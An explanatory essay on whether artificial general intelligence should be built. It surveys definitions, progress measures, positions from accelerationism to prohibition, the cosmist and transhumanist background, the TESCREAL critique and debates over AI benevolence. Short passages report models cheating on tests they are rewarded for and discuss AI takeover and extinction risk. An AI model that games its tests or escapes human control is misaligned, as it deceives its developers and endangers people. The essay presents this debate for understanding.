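# Should artificial general intelligence be built now? The arguments for and against

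## The question and the positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does nearly all human mental work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every mental task. Narrow AI does only one kind of task. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, cannot write a letter or plan a budget. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies are trying to build AGI. Some of the people working on it hope it will grow into a benevolent superintelligence that cures diseases and perhaps stops ageing, and some of the same people think it could kill everyone.

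Philosophers and a small circle of technologists had argued for decades over whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence before the debate reached US national politics in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives", as quoted by Business Today. Soon afterwards, according to the newsletter Noahpinion, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence and the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, but President Trump resisted.

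### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but few people noticed it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also chairs the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, brought it into general use from about 2004, and the writer Calum Chace credits him with coining it. Goertzel meant a machine that can make inferences well beyond its training data. In the extreme case, it could achieve any goal a computer can score, in any environment a computer can simulate. People fall far short of that, and Goertzel prefers not to measure machines against them because he regards the human level as arbitrary.

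Most later definitions again use human ability as the standard. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Well, That Happened Fast*, by Tree of Woe, quotes at length a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026. The comment defines AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and concludes that AGI already exists.

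In November 2026 Max Hodak, founder of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, also said that today's models count as AGI. Whether he is right depends on the definition. Applying several definitions to one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, shows this.

For the investor Marc Andreessen, a model need only be "as smart as a person" to count as AGI. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports an interview in which he said that models older than Astra already met this standard, because their answers were nearly always better than an expert's. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has used a more unusual test, which is whether an AI agent can make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By his own estimate, then,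 AI agents could pass his test and still be unable to build such a company.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is harder to satisfy, because it requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Research is only one occupation, and an unusually favourable one for AI. Yet even at Anthropic, where AI has sped up research a great deal, staff told outside assessors in autumn 2026 that the models help mainly as assistants to human researchers.

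The closest thing to a test for AGI in Goertzel's sense is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra's score depends on the software used to connect the model to the test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

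People who announce AGI often don't define it. Huang and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Hanna and Bender think the vagueness helps the people raising the money. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability has any special significance, because a system's effects depend on how people deploy it and how much power they give it, and because new technology spreads through an economy slowly, however capable it is.

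That last argument has force for hospitals and law firms, but less for AI research, where the company that makes a new model can put it to work the same day. Most arguments for or against building AGI depend on AI having particular abilities, not on a sharp threshold. Widespread unemployment might follow from AI at roughly the human level, whereas the hope of ending ageing and the fear of human extinction usually depend on AI well beyond that level. So someone can accept Hodak's claim about today's models while conceding very little about superintelligence.

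### Terms that the arguments share

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. Suppose developers reward a model for passing tests, and the model learns to cheat on them. It is then pursuing high scores, which nobody wanted for their own sake. Punishing the cheating may not help. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots, said in lectures republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

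An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. If a model could halve the time needed to develop its successor, and the successor could do the same again, advances that once took years would soon take months. Some writers use the term only when no human takes part, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* does. No laboratory has reported that, but recursive self-improvement in the looser sense, where humans still take part, has probably started.

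The catastrophe probability, often written P(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. People often use the same name for estimates of other things, so the following figures differ without contradicting each other. A survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, covered both extinction and outcomes about as bad. The median answer was 5 to 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was 15 to 20% because a minority gave very high numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI within the decade at more than 10%. Christiano's estimate is close to 50%, but it is for an AI takeover and assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

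The last two positions concern whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose we could launch a superintelligence today, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or in fifty years, with a 1% chance, and that it would cure ageing if it went well. Most people now over forty would die before the later launch, so the early one is better for them, and a person-affecting view can favour it for that reason. On an impersonal view, launching early adds nine percentage points to the risk of losing every future generation that might ever live, and avoiding that is well worth a fifty-year delay.

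### Whether, when and who

People who disagree about AGI are often answering different questions. One is whether anyone should build it at all. Another is when to build it, since a person may want superintelligence eventually and still think 2027 is far too early. A third is who should build it: a private company, a government, an international body, or an open-source project that nobody owns.

People who agree on whether and when to build superintelligence can still disagree about who should host it. By Goertzel's account, both he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, want it as soon as possible. But Altman trusts big technology companies or individual governments to host it, while Goertzel wants a decentralised, democratically run movement along the lines of Linux.

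The most common argument inside the laboratories moves from a claim about who will build AGI to a conclusion about when, without addressing whether anyone should. According to Noahpinion, many researchers feel that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the technology anyway, so they had better get there first. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, challenged this omission in November 2026. He urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the safest route to it is open to discussion.

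### The positions

Some people want to build AGI and superintelligence as soon as possible. Goertzel argues that a benign superintelligence could bring about almost any good outcome people can name, and he wants governments to spend on it as they spent on rescuing banks in 2008. Trump's reason is competition with China rather than the benefits to humanity, and he says that "whoever wins AI wins".

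The philosopher Nick Bostrom would develop AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment. He argues that people die every day while the world waits for AGI, and that safety researchers will learn the most per month when they can study the nearly finished system.

Others want to pace development by slowing the growth of capability, without a full halt, so that safety work keeps up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this on 12 September 2026, arguing that investing in safety is no longer enough if capability outpaces it. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. Christiano also wants to slow down now, mainly so that governments and companies have the security and rules they need to slow down much more later. He and Bostrom both expect a moment near the end of development when caution matters most, but they disagree about whether it is wise to develop at full speed until then.

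A stricter group would prohibit superintelligence until its builders meet stated conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, requires broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed it and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants a pause in the training of the most advanced models. When he said so at a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November 2026, Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Someone could share this objection to enforcement and still agree with Hendrycks about the danger.

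The most restrictive position is that AGI should never be built. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody has shown how a less intelligent party could control a far more intelligent one indefinitely, and that a single failure at any point in the future would be enough to cause catastrophe. He would build only narrow AI. The activist group Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban. For the next few years, its demands amount to nearly the same policy as those of the conditional prohibitionists. The two policies would clearly diverge in practice only if somebody announced that the conditions for building AGI had been met.

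### How close AI is at the end of 2026

All these positions were available ten years ago. What has changed is how soon someone may have to act on one of them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the task horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in December 2025 the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, which matters more to an employer who needs reliable work, the horizon fell to 27 minutes.

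The horizon used to double about every seven months, which is growth by a factor of roughly 3.3 a year. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, though it predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks.

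The figures most relevant to recursive self-improvement concern the laboratories' own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted by the blogger TheZvi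 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI, but with a great deal of uncertainty.

Much larger estimates exist, but they measure individual productivity or code output. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than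 doubled a researcher's effective output if code quality has not fallen, though some of his colleagues disagree. The speed-up is smaller in measures that are further from writing code and closer to producing better models.

The doubling could be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can do little to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the redactions were a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that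 many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR found that Anthropic's own risk report, published in August, had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company exaggerating its progress to investors would not be expected to understate it.

It is much less certain that the acceleration will continue. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and said it was not confident.

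Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. TheZvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts, counting only the scenarios in which AGI arrives before 2100. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, thinks today's language models are imitators and that the industry has been promising success "next year" for 25 years.

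The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The Institute asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than automating research at one laboratory. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about whether the recent pace will last. The short-range record slightly favours the faster forecasts. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

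## Cosmism and transhumanism

People hoped to abolish death and spread intelligence through space long before computers existed. AGI researchers took these hopes from Russian cosmism, a movement of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. The people most afraid of AGI often come from the same background as its keenest supporters.

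### The Russian cosmists

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian. His followers published his papers after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Fedorov thought people die because blind natural forces kill them, and that humans, as the part of nature that can reason, have a duty to control those forces. He wanted armies to fight drought and disease instead of one another.

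Nikolai Fedorov wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, as well as abolish death for the living. He argued that children owe their lives to their parents, so a generation that made itself immortal and left its parents dead would be ignoring a debt. Since the Earth could not feed everyone who had ever lived, humanity would also have to settle other planets.

Fedorov's idea that the dead could be resurrected is very hard to believe. Nobody knows how to do it, and a perfect copy of a dead person might not be the same person. But he also argued that death is a technical problem and that a society able to work on it has a duty to do so, which doesn't depend on resurrection being possible. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing can use this argument as a reason to build it quickly.

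Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) read as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, and became a provincial schoolteacher and a founder of the theory of spaceflight. He expected the settlement of space to perfect humanity and make it immortal. He also believed that atoms can feel in a rudimentary way and that they pass through many organisms over time, so he cared about how much happy life the universe contains rather than which creatures live it. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he therefore accepted that advanced beings should painlessly end primitive life that suffers and replace it with better life. He thought intelligence should fill the universe, a claim that applies to machines as easily as to people.

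### From Huxley to Kurzweil

The British biologist Julian Huxley made "transhumanism" the name of a programme in a 1957 essay. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes his statement that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley was thinking of heredity and social conditions, not computers. But his claim that present-day humans are not the end point of evolution and may direct what comes next carries over to AGI. Someone who accepts this claim can't object to superintelligence merely because it would exceed human ability, and needs a further reason, such as danger.

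From 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow organised the extropians, the first group of modern transhumanists. More defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and the extropians recognised no natural limit to any of these. They trusted free individuals and markets to steer technology better than governments could, and they regarded pessimism as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Applied to AGI, these views amount to a case against regulation. The claim about pessimism is the weakest part of that case, because worrying about a superintelligence wouldn't give it dangerous goals in the way that investors' fear of a bankruptcy can help cause one.

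Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the movement more academic respectability. The association later became Humanity+, and by 2010 Ben Goertzel had served as its chairman.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, gave the movement a timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Assuming that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially, he predicted human-level AI by 2029. He expected the singularity, a point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow, in 2045. He thought the machine intelligence created that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, and that machine intelligence would eventually spread outwards and "wake up" the universe.

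The trend in prices was the strong part of this argument. But a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without a program, and Kurzweil expected scientists to get much of that program by scanning brains. Companies instead made most of their progress by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, which required the growth in computing power that Kurzweil predicted but no brain scans.

### *A Cosmist Manifesto*

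In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) tried to turn these ideas into a practical philosophy. He chose the word "Cosmism" because "transhumanism" kept the focus on humanity, and because he felt an affinity with earlier cosmists such as Tsiolkovsky. He opens with ten convictions adapted from a list the futurist Giulio Prisco had posted to a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers.

According to the list, humans will merge with technology. They will develop sentient AI and learn to upload their minds to computers, which would let them live indefinitely. They will settle among the stars and build virtual worlds that sentient beings can inhabit. Through "spacetime engineering" they will achieve most of what religions have promised, and eventually they will raise the dead by "copying them to the future", a new form of Fedorov's task. Intelligent life will direct the evolution of the cosmos.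 Material scarcity will shrink until every mind that wants wealth and growth can have them, new ethical systems will appear, and experience will become far better for humans and their successors.

Prisco explained that "will" in the ten convictions expresses an intention, not a prediction: "we want to do this, we are confident that we can do it". The convictions would need a great deal of evidence if they were predictions, and Goertzel mostly leaves that to Kurzweil and other authors. Read as intentions, they depend on the values behind them. Goertzel proposes Joy, Growth and Choice as goals for all sentient beings and for the cosmos as well as for oneself. He admits that nobody can prove such values correct and that people either adopt them or don't.

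An argument for AGI follows from the principles of the *Manifesto*, though it never sets one out in numbered steps. The *Manifesto* says that joy, growth and choice are good for any being that can have them, and that the human brain restricts all three. Goertzel thinks that no ideal society is possible with human brains as they are, and that even meditation and psychedelic drugs can't fully free the mind from these limits. He also thinks people can probably create minds whose intelligence and experience go vastly beyond ours, in effect "gods", and perhaps become gods themselves. So someone who shares his values has a reason to build such minds, both for the lives they would lead and for the help they could give everyone else.

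The last step is the weak point, because a superintelligence could grow enormously and leave people with no growth. Prisco's list includes the hope that "new systems of self-regulation" will prevent new minds from exhausting the resources of the cosmos, but it doesn't describe those systems. Goertzel calls compassion a critical principle of the universe, and the *Manifesto*'s case depends on his separate argument that AGI can be made kind.

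Choice is also a problem, because many people would choose not to live alongside godlike minds. According to the list, those who wish to remain human can do so, with more options than before, but they would keep those options only as long as the more powerful minds allowed it.

Some cosmists would build AGI even if this last step failed. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whose use of the word "Cosmist" Goertzel cites approvingly, considers the fate of one species insignificant compared with the universe's. Goertzel cares more about people. He worries about how fast a human mind could change without losing its humanity or identity, although he thinks the self is less real than it feels.

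### The enthusiast who changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the extropians' mailing list as a teenager and wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to create something smarter than itself, which could deal with any remaining problems. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to hasten the singularity.

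He argued that there was no need to worry about the machine's goals. If nothing is really valuable, nobody loses anything of value when the machine takes over. If some things really are valuable, a superintelligence would be better than any human at finding out what they are, and it would act accordingly. He concluded that building it was right in either case.

In a series of posts in 2008, he explained that the mistake was in the words "act accordingly". A machine can understand what people value and still pursue something else, because knowing a fact about value doesn't give it a motive. To make it care about human welfare, its makers have to build that into its goals, and he came to believe that this was very hard. He began working on the problem in the early 2000s and grew steadily more pessimistic. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that a superintelligence built under anything like present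 conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth", and called for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by military strikes on data centres that violated it.

The institute took some time to accept his view fully. Goertzel was its director of research before he finished the *Manifesto*. In October 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea", that AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had first proved it safe.

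The two men still agree about a great deal. Goertzel counts death among the absurd horrors that science should abolish. Yudkowsky also sees death as an evil to be defeated, and has arranged for cryonic preservation in the hope that future doctors can revive him. Both think that superintelligence is possible and that the future of much more than the Earth depends on it. Asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that as long as enough people survived to rebuild, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday", as quoted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds a similar agreement between Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, who both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread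 across the stars.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about what a superintelligence built with current methods would do. Goertzel expects that developers can make it benevolent, while Yudkowsky expects it to have its own goals that are incompatible with human survival. Their shared belief that the stakes are cosmic can't settle the disagreement, because it makes success more valuable and failure worse.

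### Links to the AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies knew people in this circle, and several took money from them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind and later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him for a book published in 2007. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010 DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute ran, and he invested in their company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later helped found the Future of Life Institute, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

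The links to OpenAI are also direct. Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among those who pledged $1 billion to it in 2015. Although Yudkowsky is the leading opponent of AGI, Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also has transhumanist interests. According to Truthdig, he put $180 million into a company that aims to extend human life and joined the waiting list of another that hopes to preserve brains for uploading.

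Anthropic's connection came mainly through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Globaia reports that Anthropic raised $704 million in about its first year, including $500 million from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

Some other links that people cite are much weaker. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

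Even the well-supported links show only how the companies started. The early backers funded them when few ordinary investors would have considered AGI, so they probably made the race start sooner. But Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, was ten times what the founders had pledged, and Microsoft didn't need cosmist beliefs to justify it.

### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement against people like Yudkowsky. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos and later started a computing company called Extropic. He and the movement's other founders argued from thermodynamics that physical systems tend to evolve towards forms that are better at capturing and using energy. They believed that life, markets and AI all continue this tendency, so people should speed it up and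 follow what they called the "will of the universe". They said they had no particular loyalty to biological minds.

The physics is disputed, but the argument would fail even if the physics were right, because a tendency in nature doesn't create a duty to help it along. Bodies tend to age and die, for example, and accelerationists don't conclude that people should speed this up. To reach their conclusion, the founders must also claim that more intelligence and more energy use are good, which is what their opponents question.

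Andreessen took up the cause in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He relies less on physics and more on the benefits to people. He argues that AI will prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other causes, so slowing it down would cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He names existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes. He also invokes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and lists Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". Unlike the founders of e/acc, he insists that people will remain the masters of their technology.

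Andreessen counts the people faster AI might save but leaves out those it might kill. That would be reasonable if the chance of catastrophe were practically zero, which he seems to believe. He thinks the fear is mistaken because AI is a machine with no wants of its own. An accelerationist who accepted even a 5% chance of extinction would have to count the possible deaths too.

Accelerationism has no formal membership, so its strength in 2026 is best judged by what powerful people do. In August 2025, Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. By September 2026, when Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, the accelerationists' policy had more support in the White House than among the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

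### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the quarrel between enthusiasts and pessimists hides what the two sides have in common. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they named these shared ideas the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

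Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. In their account, Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Huxley, who presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, passed the aim of improving the species on to transhumanism. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or shared its members, and wealthy adherents then funded the pursuit of AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. The two still think the ideologies drive the race to build it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that, as a result, racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

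Some of the evidence is strong. In the 1990s Bostrom sent a racist email to the extropians' mailing list. He has apologised for it, but Truthdig objects that he didn't withdraw the email's claim about race and intelligence. Truthdig also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that humanity might become less intelligent if clever people have fewer children. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because his next point in the original 2002 paper is that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century.

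Even if the whole history is accurate, it doesn't show that any argument for AGI is unsound. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of him. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to Christian theological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century. If bad or forgotten origins were enough to refute a view, they would refute the critique as well.

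The origins of a claim matter more when the public has to trust the people making it. Outsiders can't check most predictions about superintelligence, and a group that has hoped for it since adolescence may overrate its likelihood and its benefits. Studying the history of an idea can also reveal an assumption that nobody has defended. If a researcher treats intelligence as a single scale and as the measure of a being's worth, it is fair to ask where that idea came from and to expect an argument for it. A good argument would be enough, whatever the idea's origins.

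The history also only partly supports the charge of eugenics. Globaia presents all seven ideologies as branches of eugenics, but *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, gives the movement a second origin in Russian cosmism. The cosmist Fedorov wanted to resurrect every human being who had ever lived, which is nearly the opposite of selecting the fit. The charge fits Tsiolkovsky much better, because he planned to eliminate life he considered inferior.

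Whether the TESCREAL bundle is a single ideology depends on how loosely one defines it. Truthdig counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList", and treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism. On that definition, almost everyone in the field qualifies. Brennan replies that people often accept one idea without the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may fear advanced AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan finds the label useful in the way "liberal democracy" would be for explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, because it describes what the parties take for granted, though not how they will vote.

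Yudkowsky wants to stop the race and Andreessen wants to speed it up, so the beliefs they share can't explain either man's position. This is a serious problem for a theory about what drives the race. Torres answers, according to DAIR, that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That is roughly true of the distant future, but governments have to decide what to allow in the next few years. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on that question.

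James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the political left. They compare the critique to a conspiracy theory in which a Silicon Valley elite promotes a single reactionary creed, and they want a left-wing futurism that keeps the same ambitions under different politics. They were still arguing against the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* The comparison is too harsh, since the funding links are public and mostly well documented. But someone can want longer lives and better minds for everyone without trusting billionaires to provide them.

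Brennan goes further and claims that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual, because anyone who thinks AI may cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This argument is convincing when the estimated risk is high, but at low estimates, whether someone worries can depend on whether they take a person-affecting or an impersonal view.

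Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do. A system meant to do any task in any circumstances has no defined job, so nobody can design a test to show that it is safe. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a science model that Meta withdrew three days after releasing it in 2022, because it had produced confident nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. A developer could answer that people are general-purpose too, and that society deals with this by licensing them for particular roles, such as surgeon or pilot. This answer works fairly well for a model that stays in the role its owner gives it, but much less well for a superintelligence, which could do a great deal of harm outside any role it had been tested for.

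## Whether a superintelligence would be benevolent

Goertzel and Yudkowsky's disagreement about superintelligence is mostly about how minds work, but it is also partly about what "benevolent" means.

### Four meanings of "benevolent"

A benevolent superintelligence might obey its makers. It might give people what they want, or what they would want if they were better informed. Or it might do whatever it judged to be good.

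Suppose a company owns a superintelligence and also sells a popular sleeping pill. Only the company knows that the pill slowly damages memory. A safe alternative exists, but it has to come from the glands of farmed pigs. A system that followed the company's orders would sell the pill at the most profitable price. A system that gave people what they want would hand out the pill for free, because people are asking for it. A system that gave them what they would want if they knew about the damage would replace the pill with the pig extract. A system that did what it judged to be good might decide that farming pigs for human sleep is wrong and supply neither drug.

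Goertzel wants AI to have something close to independent goodness and to respect human choice. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes a "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's term for AI that acts for human benefit) as one that serves people's joy, growth and choice, the values of *A Cosmist Manifesto*. A passage on P2P Foundation's *Beneficial General Intelligence* page goes further, describing new intelligences as humanity's "companions and allies", free to develop in their own way and never merely tools. An AI with that freedom might disagree with humans about moral questions, such as how we treat pigs.

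In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version based on better-informed wishes, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be. A program would predict what everyone would want under those conditions, and the superintelligence would act where the predictions agreed. Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent, so his extrapolated wish would be to leave them alone.

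Goertzel and Pitt object that there are many ways to do the extrapolation, and that choosing between them takes subtle human judgement. Someone would have to decide, for example, how long the imagined Bob gets to reflect. They also see no strong reason to expect everyone's wishes to converge. This is less of a problem because the superintelligence would act only where the wishes agreed, but if they agreed on very little, it could do very little for anyone.

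Goertzel's alternative, coherent blended volition, starts from the values people already hold. It would exclude killing Martians because few people want that and it fits badly with the rest of what humanity values. People would work out the blend themselves in long discussions, and everyone would have to agree that it preserved enough of their own view. This avoids trusting a machine to decide what people really want. But the people in the discussions could still choose the sleeping pill if nobody told them it was harmful, and among eight billion people, some would probably reject any blend.

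### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. There are a few exceptions to the thesis, such as a mind whose only goal was to become stupid, because it wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

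If the orthogonality thesis is true, Yudkowsky was wrong when he was young to be confident that a superintelligence would be benevolent. But the thesis shows only that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence is possible, not how likely one is.

Goertzel (2015) complains in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often miss this distinction. In his view, they show that the worst outcomes would be terrible and then talk as if they had shown that those outcomes were likely. He repeated the complaint in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who is much more pessimistic. In Shapira's published transcript, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel accepted that the thesis is probably true in principle. He still called it "very dishonest and misleading", because a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of it and some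 combinations may be extremely unlikely. When Shapira asked for his probability of catastrophe, he answered "π percent", since he thinks nobody has a rational way to estimate it.

Yudkowsky has also argued that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel replies that developers start from human culture and human purposes rather than choosing a mind at random. He compares the argument to worrying that a random child wouldn't love him, even though his own children aren't random.

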